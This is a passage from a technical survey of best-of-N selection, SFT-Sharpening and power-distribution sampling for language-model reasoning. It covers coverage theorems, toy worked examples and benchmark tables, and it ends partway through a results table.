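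Chen and colleagues prove such a link in general for tasks with a right-or-wrong reward. They compare the success rate of any chosen reference with that of best-of-N when the true reward picks the winner. With a number of draws proportional to N, best-of-N falls short of the reference by an amount on the order of the profile at N. Exactly N draws may not be enough. In the example, the profile drops to zero just above N = 1,000, but 1,000 draws still miss on 18% of prompts, and 3,000 draws miss on 2.5%.

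This applies even if some responses in the training data are incorrect. Suppose 10% of responses drawn from the data distribution are correct, and let the reference be that distribution restricted to correct responses. Each correct response is then ten times as likely under the reference as in the data. If the model's profile relative to the data is ε at N/10, its profile relative to the reference is at most 10ε at N.

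A low loss does guarantee some coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that, for N ≥ e,

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) ≤ D_KL(π ‖ π̂) / log(N/e).

By this formula, reducing the shortfall to ε requires on the order of exp(D_KL/ε) draws. No tighter formula holds for every pair of distributions, but this one often greatly overestimates the number needed. In the half-and-half example, the divergence is about 4, so the formula gives more than 10¹⁷ draws for a shortfall of 10%, when about 1,600 are enough.

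One reason for the gap is that the loss can heavily penalize a model for rare events it has never seen. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that only estimates how often a yes-or-no event happens. If the event has probability 1% and the training data contain 20 examples, there is an 82% chance that none of them includes the event. A model that matches the observed frequency then gives the event probability zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Its coverage profile is only 0.01 at every N, because it fails to cover 1% of the responses.

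Response length also matters, because the divergence for a whole response sums the errors at every token and so can grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens even for a simple model class with one parameter. In their experiments on a synthetic graph-reasoning task, the final divergence rose linearly with sequence length, while the coverage profile hardly changed.

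On the same task, the researchers compared models saved at different points in training. The divergence fell steadily as training went on, but coverage sometimes got worse. For small N, both quantities predicted about equally well how often at least one of N responses succeeded, and for large N the coverage profile predicted it better. A tournament between the saved models also chose better models for best-of-N than choosing by lowest divergence. This is good evidence that a model with lower average loss can be worse for best-of-N, but it comes from a small artificial task where the researchers knew the distribution that generated the data.

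Both the profile and the KL divergence depend on the probability of each response under the data distribution. This probability is usually unavailable because nobody can compute it for text from the internet, which limits the practical use of the profile. The loss is popular partly because developers can measure it. Chen and colleagues offer the tournament as a substitute, and note that the problem disappears when the data come from another model whose probabilities are available.

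Their main theorem addresses why ordinary training gives good coverage. If the model class contains the data distribution and training finds the best-fitting member, the coverage profile shrinks as the data grow, with no explicit dependence on response length, and part of it shrinks further as N rises. They also analyze a more realistic training method, one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters a little after each example. In simplified models with fixed features trained this way, longer responses can worsen coverage, but normalizing the size of each update removes that dependence. A base model's coverage therefore depends on both its training data and its training method.

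### Choosing with an imperfect reward

With a perfect score, more draws never hurt. In practice the score is often a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements or correctness, and it makes mistakes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how coverage and these mistakes combine. They measure the error of a reward model r̂ on a prompt by

ε_RM² = E_{y∼π_base(·|x)}[ (r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))² ],

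where r* is the true reward. This is the average squared error on responses that the base model itself produces. They measure coverage relative to a comparator π*, a hypothetical model with high true reward, as the average of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x) over responses drawn from π*. If the comparator always gives the most likely response, this is 1/p, the same quantity that C_cov averages over prompts.

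Errors on rare responses barely affect the average but can decide which response wins. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the typical error ε_RM is 0.04. A group of responses with a total probability of 1% could then have rewards that are wrong by 0.4, because 0.01 × 0.4² = 0.04². If the good responses are in such a group, a method that trusts the reward model may pass them over. Huang and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. For any method and any coverage level C* of at least 16 that the base model allows, some true reward and some reward model with error ε_RM leave the method short of the comparator by at least

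¼ · √(C* · ε_RM²),

however many responses it draws. With C* = 100 and ε_RM = 0.04, the shortfall is at least 0.1, so poor coverage makes the same reward model less useful.

Best-of-N can do worse than this limit. Up to constants, and provided N is large enough relative to the coverage, its shortfall is at most

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε_RM) / N + √(N · ε_RM²),

where C is the coverage number for the comparator and R_max is the largest possible reward. The first term falls as N grows, because more draws make a good response more likely to appear. The second term rises, because more draws also make it more likely that a rare response with a badly inflated reward appears and wins.

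With the same typical error of 0.04, a group of useless responses whose total probability is 1 in 625 could receive the full reward of 1. A single draw would almost never come from this group, but 625 draws would include at least one such response 63% of the time, and best-of-N would then tend to choose it. Huang and colleagues show that such cases exist for every large enough N, so the rising term is not an artefact of the proof. Even with the best choice of N, the guaranteed bound on best-of-N's loss shrinks only as ε_RM^(2/3), while the unavoidable loss shrinks as ε_RM. Best-of-N comes close to the unavoidable loss under the stricter condition that no response is much more likely under the comparator than under the base model.

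They also propose a method that avoids the problem, InferenceTimePessimism. Instead of taking the response with the highest reward, it samples from the base model's distribution with each response reweighted by

w(y) = max(0, (r̂(x, y) − λ) / η),

where η sets the degree of caution and λ makes the weights average 1 over the base model's responses. In practice the algorithm estimates λ from N draws, then accepts or rejects fresh draws with a probability proportional to their weights. Because the weight rises only linearly with the reward, it has a ceiling. With η = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than 11 times as likely as it was under the base model. The useless group from the example could therefore reach at most about 1.8% of the probability, however many responses the algorithm drew. With a suitable η, the shortfall matches the lower limit up to constants,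 although choosing that η requires knowing the coverage and the reward model's error.

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with four reward models, using up to 8,192 draws per prompt. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model and the smallest reward model (1.4 billion parameters), best-of-N lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6% relative to the base model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, within the margin of error. With the largest reward model (7 billion parameters), best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because they picked its best η for each case but kept N fixed for best-of-N.

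They suspect that the methods performed so similarly because each answer was graded only as right or wrong. If the comparator is the base model restricted to its correct responses, each of those responses becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/q(x), where q(x) is the base model's probability of answering correctly. The stricter coverage condition is then no harder to meet than the ordinary one, and best-of-N should do nearly as well as any method if N is well chosen. They expect a larger difference on tasks that also grade the reasoning in a proof, but did not test any.

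## Best-of-N selection and training on the winners

To amortize best-of-N, Huang and colleagues train the model on the winning responses. They call the method SFT-Sharpening because the training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It works with any self-reward, but the version described here uses the log-probability.

### The procedure on the toy model

The developer starts with n prompts, x_1 to x_n, and takes three steps:

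1. Draw N responses to each prompt from the base model.
2. Compute the log-probability of every response under the base model, and keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the winner, y_i^BoN.
3. Fine-tune the model on the n pairs of prompt and winner, which means finding the model in the class Π that makes the winners most probable:

π̂ = argmax_{π∈Π} Σ_i log π(y_i^BoN | x_i).

In the toy model, B1 wins whenever it is among the draws. A1 wins if it is among the draws and B1 is not. The probability that A1 wins is 0.64^N − 0.52^N, because 0.52 is the total probability of the responses less likely than A1.

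| Winner | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| A1 | 0.120 | 0.139 | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| A2 to A9, together | 0.480 | 0.269 | 0.073 | 0.001 |
| B2 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

B1 wins with probability 0.83 at four draws and 0.99 at ten.

Fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce these frequencies, including those of the less likely winners. If a thousand training prompts all behaved like the toy prompt, then with N = 4 about 832 of the winners would be B1, 95 would be A1, and 73 would be one of A2 to A9. A model that fitted these examples exactly would give B1 in 83% of single draws, up from 36%.

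To do so, the model has to begin with B 83% of the time instead of 40%, whereas a lower temperature would make it begin with A more often. The winners are whole responses, so how often each first token appears among them already reflects what can follow it.

The training examples do not record the scores, so a narrow win and a wide one produce the same kind of example. The N − 1 losing responses are not used in training. Huang and colleagues call this a drawback of the method.

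### How many prompts and draws the method needs

The main theorem on SFT-Sharpening bounds the share of prompts on which the trained model fails, meaning that it gives the most likely response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Let the number of draws be N = N* · log(2/δ), where N* is a number the developer chooses, and let ρ be the chance that the guarantee fails through an unlucky sample. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

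P_{x∼μ}[ π̂(y*(x) | x) ≤ 1 − δ ] ≲ log(|Π|/ρ) / (δn) + C_cov / N*,

where ≲ hides a constant factor.

The term C_cov/N* accounts for the error from drawing too few responses. A prompt is well covered if the base model gives its most likely response a probability of at least 1/N*. On such a prompt, the probability that all N draws miss that response is at most δ/2. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction C_cov/N* of prompts are not well covered, and the proof counts all of them as failures.

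The term with n accounts for the error from training on too few prompts. On a well-covered prompt, best-of-N returns the most likely response with probability at least 1 − δ/2, so the trained model can differ a little from best-of-N and still succeed. The proof measures this difference by the squared Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of the two models' probabilities. A standard result on maximum-likelihood training limits the average squared distance over prompts to 2 log(|Π|/ρ)/n. On any well-covered prompt where the trained model fails, the squared distance is at least about 0.09δ. Dividing the limit on the average by this minimum shows that the share of prompts with such failures is at most about 23 · log(|Π|/ρ)/(δn).

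To keep all failures below a share ε, the developer chooses n proportional to log(|Π|/ρ)/(δε) and N* proportional to C_cov/ε. The total number of queries is then

m = n · N = O( C_cov · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δε²) ).

Halving ε doubles both the number of prompts and the number of draws per prompt, so it quadruples the total.

The lower bound for every sampling method depends on C_cov, log|Π| and 1/ε² in the same way as the upper bound. If δ is a constant, the two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors, so no method in the sample-and-evaluate framework can do much better in the worst case. The factor 1/δ appears only in the upper bound, where tightening δ from 0.4 to 0.04 means ten times as many prompts and about 2.4 times as many draws for each. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the factor is necessary, but they doubt that it matters much in practice, because greedy decoding returns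 the most likely response once δ is below one half.

The theorem also assumes that the model class Π contains the best-of-N distribution. If it does not, more training data cannot help, as in the two-token model whose features do not distinguish token 1 from token 2.

Other theoretical work has found that a model cannot in general compress step-by-step reasoning into fewer steps. Huang and colleagues argue that SFT-Sharpening is a different case, because it compresses N independent attempts that could run in parallel. The trained model can still write out its reasoning one step at a time.

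The formula doesn't predict how many prompts a real model needs. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so log|Π| is about 11 billion. Taken literally, the theorem would require more than 11 billion prompts. Fine-tuning works with far fewer because what a network learns from one prompt carries over to others, which a count of possible models doesn't capture. The theorem is more useful for showing how the amount of sampling required depends on coverage and the tolerances.

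### Stopping when the best draw is likely enough

A fixed N wastes draws on prompts where the base model is already confident. Huang and colleagues therefore analyse a variant that decides separately for each prompt when to stop. After k draws, let p_k be the highest probability that the base model gives to any response drawn so far. The learner stops at the first k for which

k ≥ s / p_k, with s = ln(2/δ).

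With δ = 0.4, s is 1.61. In the toy model, the rule lets the learner stop after 5 draws if B1 has appeared, after 14 if the best response so far is A1, and after 27 if it is one of A2 to A9. The learner stops at the fifth draw 89% of the time. Otherwise it usually continues until B1 appears. It makes about 5.3 draws on average and returns B1 99.8% of the time.

The learner does not need the value of p, the probability of the most likely response. Because p_k never exceeds p, the learner cannot stop before s/p draws, and that many draws miss the most likely response with probability at most e^(−s) = δ/2. It also stops soon after finding that response. Huang and colleagues prove that the expected number of draws is at most (s + 1)/p.

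The adaptive learner's saving in draws is largest when hard prompts are rare. Suppose the most likely response has probability 0.36 on 95% of prompts and 0.001 on the other 5%. With a fixed N, the learner needs about 1,610 draws on every prompt to get the same guarantee on the hard ones. The adaptive learner makes at most about 7 draws on an easy prompt and 2,610 on a hard one, or 137 on average. In the worst cases used to prove the lower bound, the share of hard prompts is proportional to ε, so a fixed N requires about 1/ε times as many draws as the adaptive learner.

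In the theorem for the adaptive variant, the term C_cov/N* disappears from the error because every prompt gets enough draws. The number of prompts still grows as 1/ε, but the average number of draws per prompt no longer depends on ε. The total number of draws therefore grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², which matches the lower bound for learners that may choose the number of draws for each prompt.

The rule can require more draws than necessary when several responses tie. If ten responses each have probability 0.1, any one of them counts as most likely and a single draw is enough, but the rule requires 17. It also requires an impractical number of draws for long responses. If the most likely solution to a mathematics problem has probability 2 × 10⁻⁷, the learner must make about 8 million draws before stopping. The paper's experiments use a fixed N instead.

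### Selection without training

Huang and colleagues first tested best-of-N by itself, with the log-probability as the score and N up to 50. They used the seven small models and the tasks from their coverage experiment, taking the first 256 questions of each task, or all if there were fewer. They compared the winner with greedy decoding, which needs only one response. Their table gives the relative change in accuracy at N = 50, in percent, so a rise from 60% to 66% correct is a lift of 10%.

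| Model | Competition maths (MATH) | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Logic (ProntoQA) | Biology | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-Mini | 0.7 | −2.8 | 17.0 | −4.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | 9.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 6.0 | −0.9 |
| Phi3-Small | −0.2 | 4.0 | −6.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −9.2 |
| Phi3-Medium | −2.1 | −4.4 | 1.8 | −1.5 | 3.3 | −0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.1 | 10.5 | −1.1 | 11.8 | 28.6 | 10.2 |
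| Llama3.2-3B | −7.1 | −2.6 | 3.0 | −14.9 | 126.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.4 | −11.8 | −10.4 | −0.6 | 6.7 | −7.0 |

Best-of-50 did worse than greedy decoding on 18 of the 42 pairs of model and task. The median relative lift was 1.6%, which on a baseline of 60% is about one percentage point, or two or three questions out of 256. Best-of-N beat a single random draw at temperature 1 on every pair, so the selection picks better responses. But greedy decoding is a stronger baseline than a random draw, and it uses a fiftieth of the compute of best-of-50.

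The largest lifts started from weak baselines. With greedy decoding, Llama3.2-3B answered only 14.7% of the physics questions correctly, worse than guessing among four options, so a lift of 126.7% brings it to about 33%. Mistral-7B, which improved on five of the six tasks, started at 23% on competition mathematics and reached 29%. On the true-or-false logic puzzles, the greedy accuracy of the seven models ranged from 47% to 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

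In most cases accuracy stopped rising at an N of about 10 or 20. For some pairs it fell as N grew, for which Huang and colleagues give two reasons. First, when the base model is poor at a task, its log-probabilities are a poor guide to correctness. They suggest this happened with Llama3.2-3B. Second, short responses tend to have higher log-probabilities, because every extra token lowers the total. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-3.5's most likely responses tended to leave out the reasoning needed to reach the right answer, and accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. Scores that correct for length or count votes for each final answer generally gave larger gains.

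### Training on the winners

Huang and colleagues then ran SFT-Sharpening on four pairs of model and task that looked promising in the tests without training. For each prompt, they drew 50 responses at temperature 1 and kept the most likely one. They trained with low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The table compares random samples from the trained model with the base model's greedy responses, averaged over three runs.

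| Measure | Phi3.5-Mini on MATH | Mistral-7B on MATH | Phi3.5-Mini on ProntoQA | Phi3.5-Mini on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative lift in accuracy | 19.24% ± 2.41 | 8.88% ± 5.55 | 12.46% ± 1.08 | 1.82% ± 0.64 |
| Rise in average log-probability | 48.33 ± 0.17 | 5.71 ± 3.00 | 5.64 ± 0.01 | 1.49 ± 0.55 |

All four pairs improved, even though a single random sample was compared with greedy decoding. Log-probabilities under the base model also rose, which is direct evidence that training moved the models toward responses the base model ranks highly. On competition mathematics, the rise for Phi3.5-Mini corresponds to responses about 10²¹ times as likely as the greedy ones, though shorter responses may account for part of that.

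The accuracy figures are probably optimistic. Huang and colleagues tried several training settings and reported the best checkpoint, the saved version of the model that scored highest during training. They don't mention using a separate set of questions to make these choices, so some of the gain may be luck. The gains are also relative. If Phi3.5-Mini started the logic task near the 51% it scored in the tests without training, a 12.46% gain brings it to about 57% on true-or-false questions. The result for Mistral-7B is uncertain because the margin of error is more than half the gain. The model's accuracy fell sharply at first and took about 90% of the training steps to recover, which Huang and colleagues attribute to poorly tuned training settings.

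Training did not fully match best-of-N. Phi3.5-Mini's lift on MATH is 19.24% after training and 9.9% in the earlier table, but these figures come from different set-ups. In the plots that track Phi3.5-Mini through training, the trained model stays below best-of-N with the base model. One would expect this from the theory, because the training target is the distribution of winners, and a model that copies it imperfectly will usually do worse. Huang and colleagues also trained Phi3.5-Mini on winners from 10, 25 and 50 draws on competition mathematics, and more draws gave modestly higher log-probability and accuracy.

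The experiments support the claim that a developer can move some of the computation used for search into training. They use small models from 2024 and four hand-picked pairs, so they do not show how large the effect would be for current models or how often it would appear.

### Distilling best-of-N with an outside reward

SFT-Sharpening applies an existing technique to a new score. Earlier in 2024, several groups had trained models to imitate best-of-N with an outside reward, such as a model trained on human preferences, so their improvements did not raise the data-processing puzzle. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, found that fine-tuning on the winners alone used data inefficiently and barely improved on the original model. Its alternative also trains the model on the contrast between the best and worst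 responses in each set. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, introduced another method for imitating best-of-N.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) also trains the model to match the best-of-N distribution. Fine-tuning on winners minimizes the KL divergence in one direction, which mainly penalizes a model for missing responses that best-of-N often returns. BOND adds the divergence in the other direction, which penalizes a model for producing responses that best-of-N rarely returns.

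One round of distillation can at best equal best-of-N with the original model. BOND therefore repeats the process with a moving anchor, a reference model that it updates during training. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes the update as an exponential moving average. In the toy model, with the same score in both rounds and perfect copying, two rounds of best-of-4 give the same result as one round of best-of-16. Both give B1 a probability of more than 0.999, but the two rounds use eight draws per prompt instead of sixteen. Perfect copying is a strong assumption for rare responses. If the base model gives a response probability 0.001, best-of-4 returns it for at most about four prompts in a thousand. If the model cannot generalize from those few examples, the response is no more likely when the next round starts.

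A developer can also train a model to work well with best-of-N at the time of use. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from amortization, which trains the model to do well without best-of-N. The two goals can conflict, because a perfectly sharpened model gives the same response on every draw, so best-of-N has nothing to choose between. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the two approaches on competition mathematics with Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Fine-tuning on the best of 16 responses improved best-of-N accuracy over the base model, but reinforcement learning that accounted for the later selection improved it more.

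## Sampling from a sharpened distribution without training

A developer can sharpen a model's outputs without training by sampling from the power distribution, which is the base model's distribution over whole responses, raised to a power α and renormalized. This requires no training data or reward, but the search is repeated for every question, so each answer takes several times as much computation.

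### Why a lower temperature is not enough

Lowering the temperature takes little compute, but it generally doesn't produce the power distribution. At temperature 1/α, the model raises each token's probability to the power α and renormalizes at every step, so a token's new probability doesn't depend on what can follow it. The power distribution instead raises the probabilities of whole responses to the power α and then renormalizes. The table compares the two on the toy model with α = 4.

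| Probability of | Base model | Temperature 1/4 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting with A | 0.600 | 0.835 | 0.018 |
| Starting with B | 0.400 | 0.165 | 0.982 |
| Response A1 | 0.120 | 0.557 | 0.012 |
| Response B1 | 0.360 | 0.165 | 0.982 |

At the first token, temperature sampling weights A by 0.6⁴ and B by 0.4⁴, so A is favored by about five to one. The power distribution weights whole responses instead. B1 alone has a weight of 0.36⁴, or about 0.0168, while the nine responses that start with A have a combined weight of about 0.0003. Temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of a token's continuations and then raises the total to the power α, while the power distribution raises each probability to the power α before adding.

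Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give an exact formula for the gap. It uses the Rényi entropy of order α, a measure of how widely a distribution q spreads its probability:

H_α(q) = (1 / (1 − α)) · log Σ_z q(z)^α.

The entropy is zero if one outcome is certain and log n if n outcomes are equally likely. Let q_a be the base model's distribution over everything that can follow token a. For any two candidate tokens a and b, the odds of a against b under the power distribution equal the odds at temperature 1/α multiplied by

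exp( (1 − α) · (H_α(q_a) − H_α(q_b)) ).

Since 1 − α is negative, the power distribution favours the token whose continuations are less spread out. In the toy model with α = 4, the entropy is 2.01 after A and 0.14 after B, which favours B by a factor of e^(3 × 1.87), or about 273. At temperature 1/4 the odds of B against A are about 0.2. Multiplying by 273 gives odds of about 54, which matches the probabilities of 0.982 for B and 0.018 for A in the table.

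Applying this correction requires information about all possible continuations of each candidate token, which the next-token probabilities do not contain. The two methods give the same probabilities only at the last token, because nothing follows it.

Karan and Du (2025) work out in *Reasoning with Sampling* when the power distribution prefers a token with a single continuation to a more probable token with many equally likely ones. At α = 4, a token with one continuation needs a probability of only about 0.12 to be preferred over a token with probability 0.6 and nine equally likely continuations.

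*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why sampling from the power distribution might help with reasoning. A model that has to add 2 and 2 starts with a plan 40% of the time and with a guess 60% of the time. Plans lead to the right answer in 95% of cases and guesses in 55%, so the model is right 71% of the time. Sampling at temperature 1/4 makes it guess more often and raises its accuracy only to 74%. The power distribution with α = 4 raises it to 86%, because the planned correct answer is the most likely single response. The example's probabilities were chosen so that the most likely response is correct.

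### A sampler that proposes and rejects

Sampling from the power distribution directly would require its normalizing constant, a sum over all possible responses. Karan and Du avoid the sum with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1950s physics that only needs the ratio between the probabilities of two candidates. Their sampler needs a second distribution, q, from which to propose changes, and they use the base model at temperature 1/α. It works as follows with their settings for reasoning tasks, α = 4 and blocks of 192 tokens:

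1. Extend the text by one block drawn from the proposal distribution.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, keep everything before it, and regenerate the rest up to the end of the block.
3. Replace the current text x with the new text x′ with probability

   A(x′, x) = min( 1, [π_base(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [π_base(x)^α · q(x′ | x)] ),

   where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Otherwise keep x.
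4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1, until the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The normalizing constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the acceptance rule, so it cancels. The π_base terms favour likely texts, and the q terms correct for the sampler proposing some texts more often than others. With unlimited steps, the sampled texts would follow the power distribution exactly.

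Suppose the current response in the toy model is A1 and the sampler restarts from the first token and proposes B1. The likelihood ratio raised to the fourth power is (0.36/0.12)⁴ = 81. The proposal produces A1 with probability 0.557 and B1 with probability 0.165, which adds a factor of 0.557/0.165 ≈ 3.4. The product is about 273, so the sampler always accepts B1. It accepts the reverse move, from B1 to A1, about once in 273 proposals.

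Tomihari and Sato's formula also gives 273. The proposal at temperature 1/α already raises each token's probability to the power α, so these powers cancel in the acceptance rule. The rule then depends only on the Rényi entropies of the next-token distributions along the two texts. It favors the text with the smaller total, along which the base model was more certain about the next token.

Even in the toy model, ten steps are too few. The first draw starts with A 83.5% of the time. Half of the steps then redraw only the second token, and a restart from the first token proposes B only 16.5% of the time. B1 has a probability of 0.64 after ten steps and 0.97 after fifty, close to the target of 0.98. Real responses have hundreds of tokens and far more alternatives, and Karan and Du acknowledge that the number of steps needed can grow exponentially with length in bad cases. They build the response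 in blocks to give each stage a good starting point.

The sampler also regenerates a lot of text, so a response of T tokens requires generating about N·T²/(4B) tokens, where N is the number of steps per block and B is the block size. This is 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an average response of 679 tokens, and would be 40 times as many for a response of 3,072 tokens.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

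Karan and Du compared the sampler with versions of the same models trained on competition mathematics with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards responses whose final answer a program marks as correct. They used MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and the hardest subset of GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions). The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with one final response per question.

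| Model and test | Plain sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
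| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling uses no reward or training, yet on mathematics it came within four points of reinforcement learning for both Qwen models. It beat the GRPO models on programming, which they had not been trained on. It also beat temperature 1/4 in all nine rows.

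Some of the comparisons overstate the sampler's advantage. Lowering the temperature to 1/4 accounts for most of the gain over plain sampling on mathematics (13 of the 21 points for Qwen2.5-7B) and needs no extra computation. The sampler's largest lead over GRPO is on programming with Phi-3.5-mini, where GRPO training barely improved the model's mathematics and made its programming worse. GRPO's figures also come from a single draw, while the sampler generates about nine times as many tokens. The table gives the two Qwen models identical plain-sampling scores on both HumanEval and GPQA, which is an unlikely coincidence, so one model's baseline may be wrong.

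Accuracy on MATH500 was highest at α = 4 but varied little for α ≥ 2. Two resampling steps per block raised accuracy by three to four points over none, and going from two steps to ten added at most another three to four points.

### Faster samplers

Ji and colleagues replace the accept-and-reject loop with an estimate of each candidate token's probability under the power distribution. They prove that this probability is proportional to the token's base probability raised to the power α, times a factor ζ that sums the α-th powers of the probabilities of all continuations. In the toy model, ζ is 0.0024 for A and 0.6562 for B. If continuations are drawn from the base model, ζ is also the average of their probabilities raised to the power α − 1, so a sampler can estimate it from a limited number of continuations. Ji and colleagues do this for the eight most probable candidates, with eight continuations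 each, and correct for the bias that comes from dividing one estimate by another. Without the correction, accuracy fell by 4.29% on average.

On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Ji and colleagues' sampler took 0.22 minutes per question, while Karan and Du's took 2.5. Its accuracy was about the same or better, at 70.8% against 70.6% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 75.6% against 62.2% on HumanEval. However, a simple vote among 16 sampled answers scored 78.9% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 75.8% for Ji and colleagues' sampler, 74.8% for Karan and Du's and 78.5% for GRPO.

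Sequential Monte Carlo develops many partial responses, called particles, in parallel. *Power-SMC* (2026), by Azizi and colleagues, introduces a sampler of the same name that extends every particle at temperature 1/α. At each step it multiplies each particle's weight by the sum of the α-th powers of the next-token probabilities, as *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) explains. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the sampler duplicates heavy particles and drops light ones. In the toy model, a particle that starts with B ends with 273 times the weight of one that starts with A, so a few dozen particles are enough to bring B1 close to its target probability. Azizi and colleagues report accuracy equal to or better than that of Metropolis–Hastings, at up to 17.6 times the speed.

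Azizi and colleagues prove that, among next-token rules that do not look ahead, only temperature 1/α keeps each newly drawn token from adding randomness to the weight. Tomihari and Sato prove that the best one-step rule is the power distribution's own next-token probability, which requires looking ahead. The results are compatible because they use different weights. Azizi and colleagues' weights make each partial text follow a power distribution over texts of that length, while Tomihari and Sato's make it follow the distribution of beginnings of complete responses drawn from the power distribution. A partial text can have high probability under the first distribution and still lead to poor continuations.

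Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, concentrate computation where the model is uncertain. They found that long stretches of a typical response are nearly deterministic, and that 56.7% of blocks on HumanEval contained no high-entropy tokens. Their version of Metropolis–Hastings skips such blocks. In the others, it restarts just before uncertain tokens and proposes five alternatives at a time. It ran up to 12.6 times as fast as Karan and Du's method in the same software, and had the best or joint-best accuracy in five of nine comparisons with earlier samplers. Guo and colleagues describe their method as a controlled approximation because it omits a correction for choosing restart points unevenly.

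*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies α from one question to the next. On 20 questions from MATH500, accuracy with α fixed at 4 averaged 17 percentage points below accuracy with the best α for each question, and with α fixed at 2 it averaged 13 points below. The sampler has no access to the correct answers, so it adjusts α according to whether the answers its samples agree on are also the more likely ones.

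Researchers have also combined these ideas. The sampler in *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* uses short lookahead estimates to choose which particles to keep. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs two chains, one with a low power that explores freely and one with a high power, and lets them swap texts.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

These methods all rest on the claim that sampling from the power distribution, or close to it, improves reasoning. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss disputed this claim in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026). They argue that the samplers would be exact with unlimited computation, but that at practical budgets they do not converge and only search for likely text.

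They compared 400 steps of Metropolis–Hastings with a hill climber that drops the correction for the proposal and follows only the likelihood. As α increased, the likelihood terms came to dominate the acceptance rule, and the chains stayed near likely texts instead of exploring. This diagnosis applies better to a proposal at ordinary temperature than to the one Karan and Du used, in which the token likelihoods cancel and only the entropies remain. Their proposal does not solve the convergence problem, though, because the same entropies determine the weights in Power-SMC, where they also cause trouble.

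Talwar and colleagues tracked the effective sample size of 64 particles in Power-SMC at α = 4. This number is 64 when all weights are equal and close to 1 when a single particle has nearly all the weight. It dropped to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling, and by the end of the response the particles shared only six different beginnings. On one MATH500 question, the likelihoods of the final samples fell in the same narrow band whether α was 1.5, 2 or 4, although samples from the true power distribution should become more likely as α grows.

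The lookahead estimates have a similar weakness. They average the probabilities of long continuations, each raised to the power α − 1, and the log-probabilities can differ by hundreds. If two continuations have log-probabilities of −100 and −110, the first counts e⁵, or about 150, times as much as the second at α = 1.5, and e³⁰ times as much at α = 4. In both cases the more likely continuation almost entirely determines the estimate, so the value of α hardly matters.

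Talwar and colleagues tested a simpler method to see whether the samplers' weights help beyond this search. It generates 16 responses at temperature 1/4. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four partial responses with the highest log-probability and copies them to get back to 16. They also ran ordinary best-of-N on low-temperature samples, scoring each response by its total log-probability or its average log-probability per token. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last row shows a method that trains the model toward the power distribution.

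| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base: MATH500 | GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: MATH500 | GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini: MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
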